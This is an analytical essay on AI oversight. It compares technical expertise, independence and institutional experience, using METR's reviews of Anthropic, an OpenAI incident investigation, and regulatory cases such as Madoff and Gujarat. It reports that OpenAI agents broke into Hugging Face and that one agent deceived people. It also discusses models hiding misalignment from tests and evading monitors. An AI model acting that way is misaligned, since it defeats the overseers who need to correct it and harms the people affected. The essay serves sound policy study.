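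The reviewer has to ask whether the claims could all fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned in a way the tests missed, and that monitoring misses 10% of harmful actions by models in general. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% risk that both fail. But a model that hid its misalignment from the tests is probably better than most at hiding harmful actions from the monitors. If it would evade them 60% of the time, the risk is 3%, six times as high. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by rating its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from widespread misalignment that it has not noticed, but "likely" to prevent one from misalignment it knows about. The multiplication takes no technical knowledge, but a reviewer needs to understand how tests and monitors work to know that the two numbers are connected.

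**Interviewing staff.** METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on interviews with key employees as well as internal papers and written answers. Interviews are most useful when the interviewer can follow up. If an engineer says that the company monitors its models, a knowledgeable interviewer will ask whether the monitor can stop an action or only review it afterwards. Someone who has questioned many reluctant witnesses will also be better at noticing that an engineer has avoided the question.

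### What a team can hire and what its leader must know

Specialists answer the questions they are asked. If the lead asks a security specialist whether the company protects its models from theft, the specialist may correctly say yes, and nobody will have asked whether a model could tamper with the monitor's logs. The lead therefore needs to understand tests and safety arguments well enough to see where the case is weakest. The lead can then hire people to examine the weak points, as Brundage and colleagues envisage when they recommend subcontracting and consortia. They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with endorsements in particular specialties, which would help a lead find the right person.

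A less technical lead could still do the job if a technical deputy chose the questions and had the right to record disagreements, much as the OCC documents disputes between examiners and their supervisors. This may be the most realistic arrangement for a state agency or an accounting firm. It would fail if the lead didn't understand which of the deputy's concerns mattered, or if the client saw only the lead's version. The deputy would also need enough standing to insist on asking awkward questions when time was short.

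If auditors only have to check whether a company followed its written procedures, someone who knows how to audit could lead the work and call on a model evaluator for the few items that need one. The case for a technical lead is much stronger when the overseer has to decide whether a model is safe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

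Most of the work was reviewing the safety argument. The researchers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. If risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, it may rise with the next model even if the company keeps every safeguard. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusion was correct would have approved the report without noticing this problem.

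The reviewers also had to judge Anthropic's own tests, which raised the problem of the detection rate again. They were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and they considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

For security, the researchers had to assess Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They needed technical knowledge to interpret these examples, but they could see them only because Anthropic had shown them the internal version.

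The reviewers could not do every task. They had only the report, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of how it trained the models. The review did not cover biological risk because Anthropic deals with it separately. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, so the public could read the reviewers' expert opinion only with the company's permission. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

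On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This was the first step in the plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had greater access to non-public data and again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

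Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Both statements can be true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." A reviewer needed access to the figures to make this calculation, and enough statistical knowledge to see that the estimate was too imprecise to place the true value below 2.

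METR's October and November reviews covered different risks, so comparing them does not show how much the greater access helped. Even with that access, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence. They are among the best-informed people in the field, so more expertise alone would probably not have resolved this uncertainty.

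### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After an incident, investigators have to work out what to look at. After OpenAI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

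According to METR's opening statement, republished by beSpacific (2026), the three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, took no payment from OpenAI and focused mostly on events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, because limitations in the first data had affected early versions of their report. The investigators needed statistical knowledge to recognise that their records might not be representative, and OpenAI's cooperation to get better ones.

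The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators used OpenAI's models to analyse them. METR estimated that this took about $400,000 worth of computing at list prices. One AI summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to check, its answer was that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators read the record themselves and disagreed with both AIs.

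This case is one of the clearest examples of why an overseer needs technical knowledge. Somebody who could not understand the original record would have had two AI analyses that agreed, and little reason to doubt them. Their agreement was weak evidence because similar models may miss the same problems. AI tools will let overseers get through far more material, but overseers will still have to know which passages to check by hand.

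The investigation also faced restrictions that would have applied equally to a more expert team. METR's researchers knew a good deal about how training can produce bad behaviour, and METR considers this one of the most important questions after an incident. Yet the investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators also could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

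### How much nuclear inspectors differ

If technical knowledge matters, some overseers should find more problems than others at the same site. The number of problems an inspector finds depends on both the inspector's skill and the condition of the sites inspected. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) tried to separate the two using data from more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections.

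Feinstein treated the number of violations at a plant as following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events. Suppose a plant has λ violations on average when an inspector arrives, and the inspector detects a share d of them. The inspector will record μ = λd on average, and the probability of recording exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

A single inspection cannot separate λ from d. But suppose two inspectors visit the same two plants and record these averages:

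| | Plant P | Plant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 8 | 4 |
| Inspector B | 4 | 2 |

Plant P appears to have twice as many violations as plant Q, whichever inspector visits, and inspector A appears to detect twice as many as inspector B at either plant. With many inspectors and plants, a researcher can estimate these ratios even if no inspector visits every plant. The method fails if two groups of inspectors never visit the same plants, which is one reason the NRC's regional gap is hard to interpret.

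We still can't tell from the ratios what share of violations the better inspector misses. Inspector A might be detecting all of 8 violations at plant P, or 80% of 10. Feinstein's model also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, which can help distinguish these cases. Suppose B inspects plant P first and records 4 violations, the plant fixes them, and A inspects it before any new ones appear. If there were 8 to begin with, A will find the remaining 4. If there were 10, A will find 80% of the remaining 6, or about 5. In practice new violations do appear, so the model also has to estimate how many are new.

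Feinstein found that detection rates varied among inspectors, which supports the idea that the choice of inspector matters, even within one agency that applies the same rules everywhere. But the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. If managers send their best inspectors to plants they privately believe are in trouble, the inspectors' estimated detection rates may partly reflect the plants' problems rather than their own skill.

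The variation also might not come from differences in knowledge. An inspector could record fewer violations because they work less hard, apply a more lenient standard or face pressure from their managers. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, cites a 1993 report in which NRC inspectors told the agency's inspector general that they had been discouraged from finding violations. A researcher would also need to measure what each inspector knew before attributing the difference to knowledge.

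### Madoff and the SEC

Failures can show more directly what an overseer lacked. One way to judge a failure is to ask whether a better-informed person in the same job, with the same time, superiors and legal powers, would probably have caught the problem. If so, lack of knowledge was an important cause.

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, told clients that he bought shares in large companies and used options to limit losses. In fact, he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his business between 1992 and 2008 without discovering the fraud.

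The SEC's inspector general reported in August 2009 on the agency's failure to uncover Madoff's fraud. According to beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC*, the agency had received more than ample information from detailed complaints, and the inspector general found no evidence that anyone working on the cases had a financial or other improper connection with Madoff that affected their work. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* adds that he found no evidence that senior officials tried to interfere. Bribery and orders from above are therefore unlikely explanations, which makes the Madoff case particularly useful to people who argue for putting technical knowledge first.

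Several of the mistakes look like failures of knowledge. Harry Markopolos, a former portfolio manager, repeatedly warned the SEC that Madoff's returns were impossible, arguing among other things that the strategy would have required more options than existed in the whole market. Someone who traded options could have checked this in an afternoon, but SEC staff did not appreciate how damaging it was. In one examination they concentrated on the wrong question, whether Madoff was trading ahead of customers' orders, because that was the team's area of expertise.

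Other mistakes are harder to classify, because a lack of expertise can look like a lack of time. Staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for independent data on Madoff's trades, but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. The inspector general concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud. Someone who suspected that the trades were fictitious could have checked a single day's worth. Expertise can save time because an expert knows which small piece of evidence would settle the matter.

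However, asking a third party whether the shares exist takes no knowledge of options. Auditors routinely confirm a client's bank balance with the bank. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of the account that supposedly held the shares, but they did not check it. An ordinary auditor who habitually verified claims might have discovered the fraud faster than an options trader who accepted Madoff's documents as genuine. The inspector general described the examination teams as relatively inexperienced, so the SEC seems to have been short of both technical knowledge and institutional experience.

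The SEC Office of Inspector General hired a team of experts from the consulting firm FTI to assess the SEC's examinations of Bernard Madoff's firm. Its *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* explains that the team studied the examiners' working papers and manuals, as well as witness testimony. Hiring experts was easy by then because the inspector general knew what to ask, but the SEC's examiners had needed expertise earlier, to recognize that there was something to investigate.

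### The missed corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which the plant added to its cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked from a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in.

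GAO's 2004 review found that the NRC's resident inspectors knew of boric acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with the same material, but did not know that these could indicate a serious problem. They therefore did not fully report what they had seen to colleagues, some of whom might have recognised the problem. The inspectors had access to the plant every day and had noticed the right things, so they would probably have done better with more technical knowledge, even without extra time or power.

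The NRC as an organisation knew more than its inspectors did. It had warned plants about corrosion from boric acid in 1988, 14 years before the discovery. Hiring more experts at headquarters would not have helped if the inspectors at the plant still didn't know when to call them. For AI oversight, this suggests that an evaluator reading a developer's monitoring logs must know enough to recognise what might be serious, even if somebody else will investigate it.

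Later decisions are harder to blame on ignorance. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar parts, the NRC suspected that Davis-Besse had them too. Its staff did not know about the cavity, but they knew enough to draft an order for the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. They then let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced this decision.

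Even so, knowledge had some bearing on the delay. GAO found that the NRC had relied on a flawed estimate that understated the risk. The plant's operator also admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the operator's earlier inspections of the lid. An expert might have noticed the deception, but might have needed the plant's records, not just the operator's letters, to do so. A better risk estimate would have made the delay harder to justify, though an agency worried about the owner's costs could still have chosen to delay.

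Madoff and Davis-Besse therefore support a modest version of the view. In both cases, people who understood the evidence better would probably have raised the alarm earlier, but their knowledge would have done less to ensure that their managers acted on the warning. Both cases are famous because the overseers missed so much, so we can't use them to estimate how often knowledgeable overseers fail. Investigators may also overestimate how obvious the signs were, since they already know which of hundreds of observations mattered.

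### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

Overseers of frontier AI also have to judge where the technology is heading. If they underestimate how fast it will advance, they may schedule tests too rarely or prepare for dangerous capabilities too late. Forecasts are unusually useful evidence of this judgment because anyone can eventually compare them with what happened.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in many fields, when AI would reach various milestones. The experts' median forecast for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

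In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. On the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and experts about 25%. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts were closer.

These results favour subject experts over people who are good at forecasting in general. This matters for oversight because superforecasters are chosen for careful, open-minded judgement, which might seem able to replace expertise. But the forecasts cover a single period in which AI advanced very quickly, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well, whether or not they understood it. Across all the tournament's subjects, which also included climate and biological risks, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting a benchmark score is also a different skill from finding a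 flaw in a safety test.

The experts' errors matter for oversight as much as their advantage over the superforecasters. An expert who thinks a model is a year away from a dangerous capability may see no need to test for it yet, and less knowledgeable colleagues are unlikely to object. A body that relies on experts could guard against this by running its most important tests on every new frontier model, even when its staff expect the model to lack the capabilities being tested.

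## The case for putting independence first

Technical knowledge helps an overseer find a problem but gives them no reason to report it. People who put independence first argue that skilled overseers who are rewarded for clean reports will use their skill to write them. An expert knows which tests a weak system will pass and how to make a serious gap sound like a minor limitation. On this view, hiring better experts without changing who rewards them could produce more convincing false reports.

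Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer, and a critical report would cut the auditor's chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%. Reporting honestly would cost the auditor an expected $200,000 next year. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $4 million to make lying unprofitable. If the auditor is skilled enough to cut the risk of exposure to 2%, the penalty must exceed $10 million.

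Few auditors are this calculating, but bias doesn't have to be deliberate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites research on a credit rating agency where the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Both teams worked for the same firm, so a general lack of skill there is unlikely to explain the difference.

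### Three kinds of independence

| Tie | How it can reward leniency | What can weaken it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under review | Fees, repeat business, free resources or continued access | Having someone else choose and pay the overseer | Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors |
| The industry as a future employer | The hope of a well-paid job | Cooling-off periods | California lets an auditor negotiate a job with the company once the audit ends |
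| The government of the day | Budgets, promotion or keeping a post | Fixed terms and a duty to publish | Staff at the US testing centre report informally to the White House |

A rule that removes one conflict of interest can leave another in place or create a new one. If a government agency takes over audits from private firms, the overseer no longer risks losing a client, but it may face pressure to please a minister. A government body can also have a customer's interests, as the department that inspected the Pirbright laboratory did.

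### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence for putting independence first comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The rules already covered competence. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

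Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in two industrial regions. Of the 473 eligible plants, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

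In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also rechecked some of the control plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported only 7% of control plants as over the limit, while rechecks found 59%. They also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing numbers that were legal but not conspicuously low.

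The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because plants expected the regulator to learn the truth. Part of that estimated fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution most where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

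Better auditors do not explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. Each firm had the same expertise at both kinds of plant, but different incentives. A version of this comparison that measures each reading against its recheck points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

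### What the experiment cannot separate

The Gujarat experiment tested several changes together, and only some of them concerned independence. Random assignment and central payment cut the auditor's ties to the plant. Rechecks made lying riskier, and the higher fee let auditors afford to do the work. Every plant in the treatment group got all of these changes at once, so the researchers cannot say how much each contributed.

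They doubt that the parts would work alone. A plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if no one rechecked the auditor's work. And if auditors weren't assigned at random, those known for leniency would still attract clients.

The bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that rechecks alone had an effect, since auditors at control plants reported more accurately after a recent recheck.

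Someone who prefers inspecting auditors to changing who pays them can therefore also cite Gujarat. In the $500,000 client example, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% would cut the necessary penalty from $4 million to $1 million, even if the developer still paid the auditor.

This system would be harder to run for frontier AI. Two evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding a capability, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could therefore encourage auditors to copy the prevailing view. Random assignment also requires several competent auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn, as a frontier developer's probably does.

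The study also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have colluded with the people rechecking their work. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### State and federal bank supervisors

Pressure on overseers can also come from outside the industry. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered American banks, using the same rules and rating scale. Banks in the programme cannot choose whose turn it is, and the schedule does not depend on their financial condition. So if one supervisor consistently gives worse ratings, the difference probably comes from the supervisor rather than the banks.

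*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where supervisors have the most discretion.

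The researchers tested three explanations for state supervisors' relative leniency: they wanted to protect the local economy, they lacked staff and training, or banks had captured them. The local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its supervisors' relative leniency grew by about 50%. They may have worried that strict ratings would cost jobs or reduce lending, even if they had nothing to gain personally.

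Resources also mattered, though less. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The study found no support for the idea that corruption played a part, including leniency in the hope of a job at a bank. An earlier draft by Agarwal and colleagues, from 2012, had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation.

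State supervisors were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards banks that were one standard deviation larger. This result could fit any of the three explanations, because large banks pay higher fees to the states that supervise them, employ more people and are harder to understand.

Strict ratings are not necessarily correct, but banks that state supervisors had rated much more generously than federal supervisors had were more likely to get into serious trouble later. The risk was 40% higher when the gap was one standard deviation wider, which suggests that leniency delayed action the banks needed. A letter from CSBS to the four researchers shows that two of them worked for Federal Reserve Banks when the draft appeared, and the Federal Reserve is one of the supervisors the study's findings favour. This doesn't make the results wrong, but independent replication would be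 valuable.

The study supports political independence more than it supports restrictions on jobs and shareholdings. California could face a similar conflict, because it will designate AI verifiers and also benefits from the jobs and taxes that developers bring. A state agency could want to protect those jobs and taxes even if none of its officials owned shares in a developer.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up a ten-member inquiry that included a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers and a local resident. After 900 hours of hearings, it concluded in 2012 that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture," according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

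People who put independence first can point out that NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew of the danger and did not make TEPCO deal with it, so it seems to have lacked independence more than information.

But the inquiry also found that the regulators lacked expertise, and it treated this as a cause of their capture. An agency that depends on a company to explain the company's technology will struggle to reject the explanation. The agency can end up serving the company's interests even if nobody offers its staff anything.

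A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) contrasts two styles of regulation. In the "homework style," the regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. Even a very independent regulator could set the wrong tasks. The American approach sets an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and leaves the operator to work out how to meet it. This requires more technical knowledge from the regulator, which must judge whether an unfamiliar method will work.

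Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the industry ministry. A new rule was meant to stop its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority also absorbed a separate organisation of technical specialists. The reforms addressed both independence and knowledge, so we cannot tell from any improvement since then which had been the bigger problem.

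### The American testing centre

The US testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When its last director resigned in July 2026, officials expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the head of its parent institute was still running the centre as well. An acting director may find it harder to publish a result the White House dislikes, though this depends a great deal on the person.

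The White House also has an interest in what the centre finds. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. A finding that a company was breaking its promises could embarrass the government as well as the company.

These arrangements create an opportunity for political influence, but they don't prove that anyone has used it. The Associated Press (via ABC News) reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing results that outsiders could check. The centre's small budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, is another possible source of pressure, because an agency that needs more money has a reason to please whoever can provide it.

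### Free credits and redacted reviews

METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 in model credits. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

The credits are less worrying than a fee of the same size, because METR could spend them only on running OpenAI's models. But an evaluator that needs free credits for its next investigation still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Paying for the credits from a public fund would remove this reason, though a related model might still overlook the same behaviour.

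Access can influence an evaluator much as money can. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions agreed in advance and could redact any non-public information from the report. When access is voluntary, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may be refused access next time. A legal right of access would address this problem, but a ban on fees would not.

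Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed account of a security weakness could help an attacker, and a report could reveal trade secrets or personal data. The dispute is mainly over who should decide what to withhold. Anthropic made two such decisions itself, and both may have been reasonable. It redacted nothing from METR's review of misalignment risk, but it redacted most of the key evidence on automated research.

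A public body could see the full report and rule on each disputed redaction. Its staff would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real security risk from an embarrassing result. They would also need to be independent of the government of the day, or the power to suppress a finding would move from the company to the state.

### Pooled funding and neutral assignment

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system close to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign the auditors to audits.

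Pooled funding, which Anthropic has also proposed, makes auditors less dependent on any one client. But if developers still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will get more work even when the pool pays them. Neutral assignment removes this advantage. Rechecks would still be needed to catch auditors who do poor work for a guaranteed fee, and the results from Gujarat cannot show that a system without rechecks would succeed.

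Because participation would be voluntary, a developer that disliked its assigned auditors might leave. If a few companies paid most of the fees, the threat of one leaving could put pressure on the whole fund. A compulsory fee would be safer, though it would need legislation.

The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of the government that created it. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it sees accredited private auditors as a partial remedy. But a president who can influence the clearinghouse may be able to influence which auditors get the most sensitive work. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would limit this risk, as long as the process for getting onto the list was fair.

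Even an independent auditor can achieve little if the law requires audits of the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

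### Independence without access or skill

Critics object that an independent overseer who cannot see or understand the evidence will honestly report that everything is fine. Suppose a company has 100 serious defects. A skilled auditor who depends on the company might find 80 and report a quarter of them, while an independent but unskilled auditor might find 20 and report them all. Each would report 20 defects. Making the skilled auditor fully independent would raise that number to 80, and so would giving the independent auditor the other's skill.

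Whether to put independence first depends partly on whether it is scarcer than skill and access. In Gujarat, auditors knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it honestly, so changing their incentives had a large effect. In frontier AI, skill and access are scarce too, so the same reform might achieve less.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had to a model's inner workings, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access when the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access was decisive for spotting whether a developer had secretly replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question.

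That result is a problem for anyone who would give up some access for more independence. The main reason to want an independent auditor is that the company might be dishonest, and that is when an auditor who sees only the model's answers may be easiest to fool. The experiments on replaced answers used small models, so auditors of a frontier model could need quite a different amount of access.

Supporters of independence argue, reasonably, that an independent overseer who knows what they don't understand can hire an expert, as Britain's laboratory inspectors do when they consult outside committees. An overseer who profits from clean reports has less reason to look for an expert who might disagree. But hiring experts works only if the overseer notices when they need help, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not, and if independent experts are available. In frontier AI, many of the people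 with the missing knowledge work for developers, used to work for them or rely on them for access.

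## The case for putting institutional experience first

People who put institutional experience first see oversight as a craft learned by practice. Someone can understand AI models very well and be independent of the companies that build them, but still not know how to plan a visit, document a problem, persuade someone with power to act on it or defend the finding when the company objects.

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's system for monitoring its AI agents stopped working for three weeks. A newcomer might report that monitoring "appears weak," and the company could reply that it has since improved. An experienced inspector's report would be much harder to dismiss, because the inspector would copy the logs before raising the matter, ask a named employee to confirm the dates, cite the commitment the company broke, set a deadline for repairs and return to check.

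Supporters add that organisations, more than individuals, hold much of this craft. An established regulator has files on past problems, lawyers who have defended earlier findings and staff who know which manager to call. A regulator can hire a consultant to answer a technical question, and a legislature can easily ban overseers from owning shares in the companies they oversee, but a working inspection office takes time to build.

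### The supervisor that moved to Dallas

The best evidence for this view comes from an office that suddenly lost most of its supervision staff. In the 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home mortgages. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief.

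Only two of those who stayed worked in the field. They split the region's nearly 500 thrifts between them, whereas later in the decade a supervisor normally had at most three. The office had lost the people who exercised judgement, the supervisors who questioned the value of loans and demanded corrections. A separate group of examiners, who answered to Washington, checked the thrifts' books for compliance but had no power to do either.

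The move disrupted the examiners' work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28% over the following year, and many shrank from several days to less than a day. In the 1984 financial year, trainees made up 43% of the region's examiners, compared with 22% nationally.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment because its causes were unrelated to the health of the thrifts. The office moved because Dallas had better flights and Arkansas had lost the influence in Congress that had kept it in Little Rock. The economists compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with those in the other eleven regions, which faced the same federal rules. They measured changes, so if risky lending had risen by 5 percentage points in the region and by 1 point elsewhere, they would have attributed 4 points to the loss of supervision.

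Risky property investments, such as construction loans, made up about 10% of the thrifts' assets at the end of 1982. After the move, this share rose by 3 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere on average, and by the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, looked slightly healthier than before, and this might have reassured someone who checked only the reported totals. But it looked healthier only because the thrifts made more use of accounting devices. Without these, capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other regions.

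The oil boom and bust alone does not seem to explain the risky lending. Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, but thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase in risk.

The effect on failures is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how strongly each type of risk predicted failure in other regions, then applied those estimates to the extra risk around Dallas. This gave an estimate of about 24 additional failures, costing the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Thrifts that failed in the region were also more likely to have been short of capital a year earlier, which suggests that supervisors closed them late. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021),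 reached the same main conclusions.

People who put experience first can fairly cite this as evidence that a working supervisory office matters. It is weaker evidence that veterans do better than novices, because the office lost experience and staff at the same time, and even two brilliant supervisors could not have watched 500 thrifts. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to study an office that replaced 37 veterans with 37 beginners and kept the number of examinations the same.

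In early 1986 the other regions lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice, and the growth in risky lending stopped. The visitors knew the job but had no inside knowledge of these particular thrifts, so industry experience seems to have been enough to stop the growth, at least with 250 extra people. Kandrac and Schlusche think local knowledge might have made the visitors even more effective.

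### Career managers and political appointees

A study of federal managers comes closer to isolating the effect of experience, although few of them ran oversight programmes. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) used scores out of 100 that the White House budget office gave to 614 programmes under President George W. Bush. Half of each score depended on results and the rest on the programme's purpose, planning and management.

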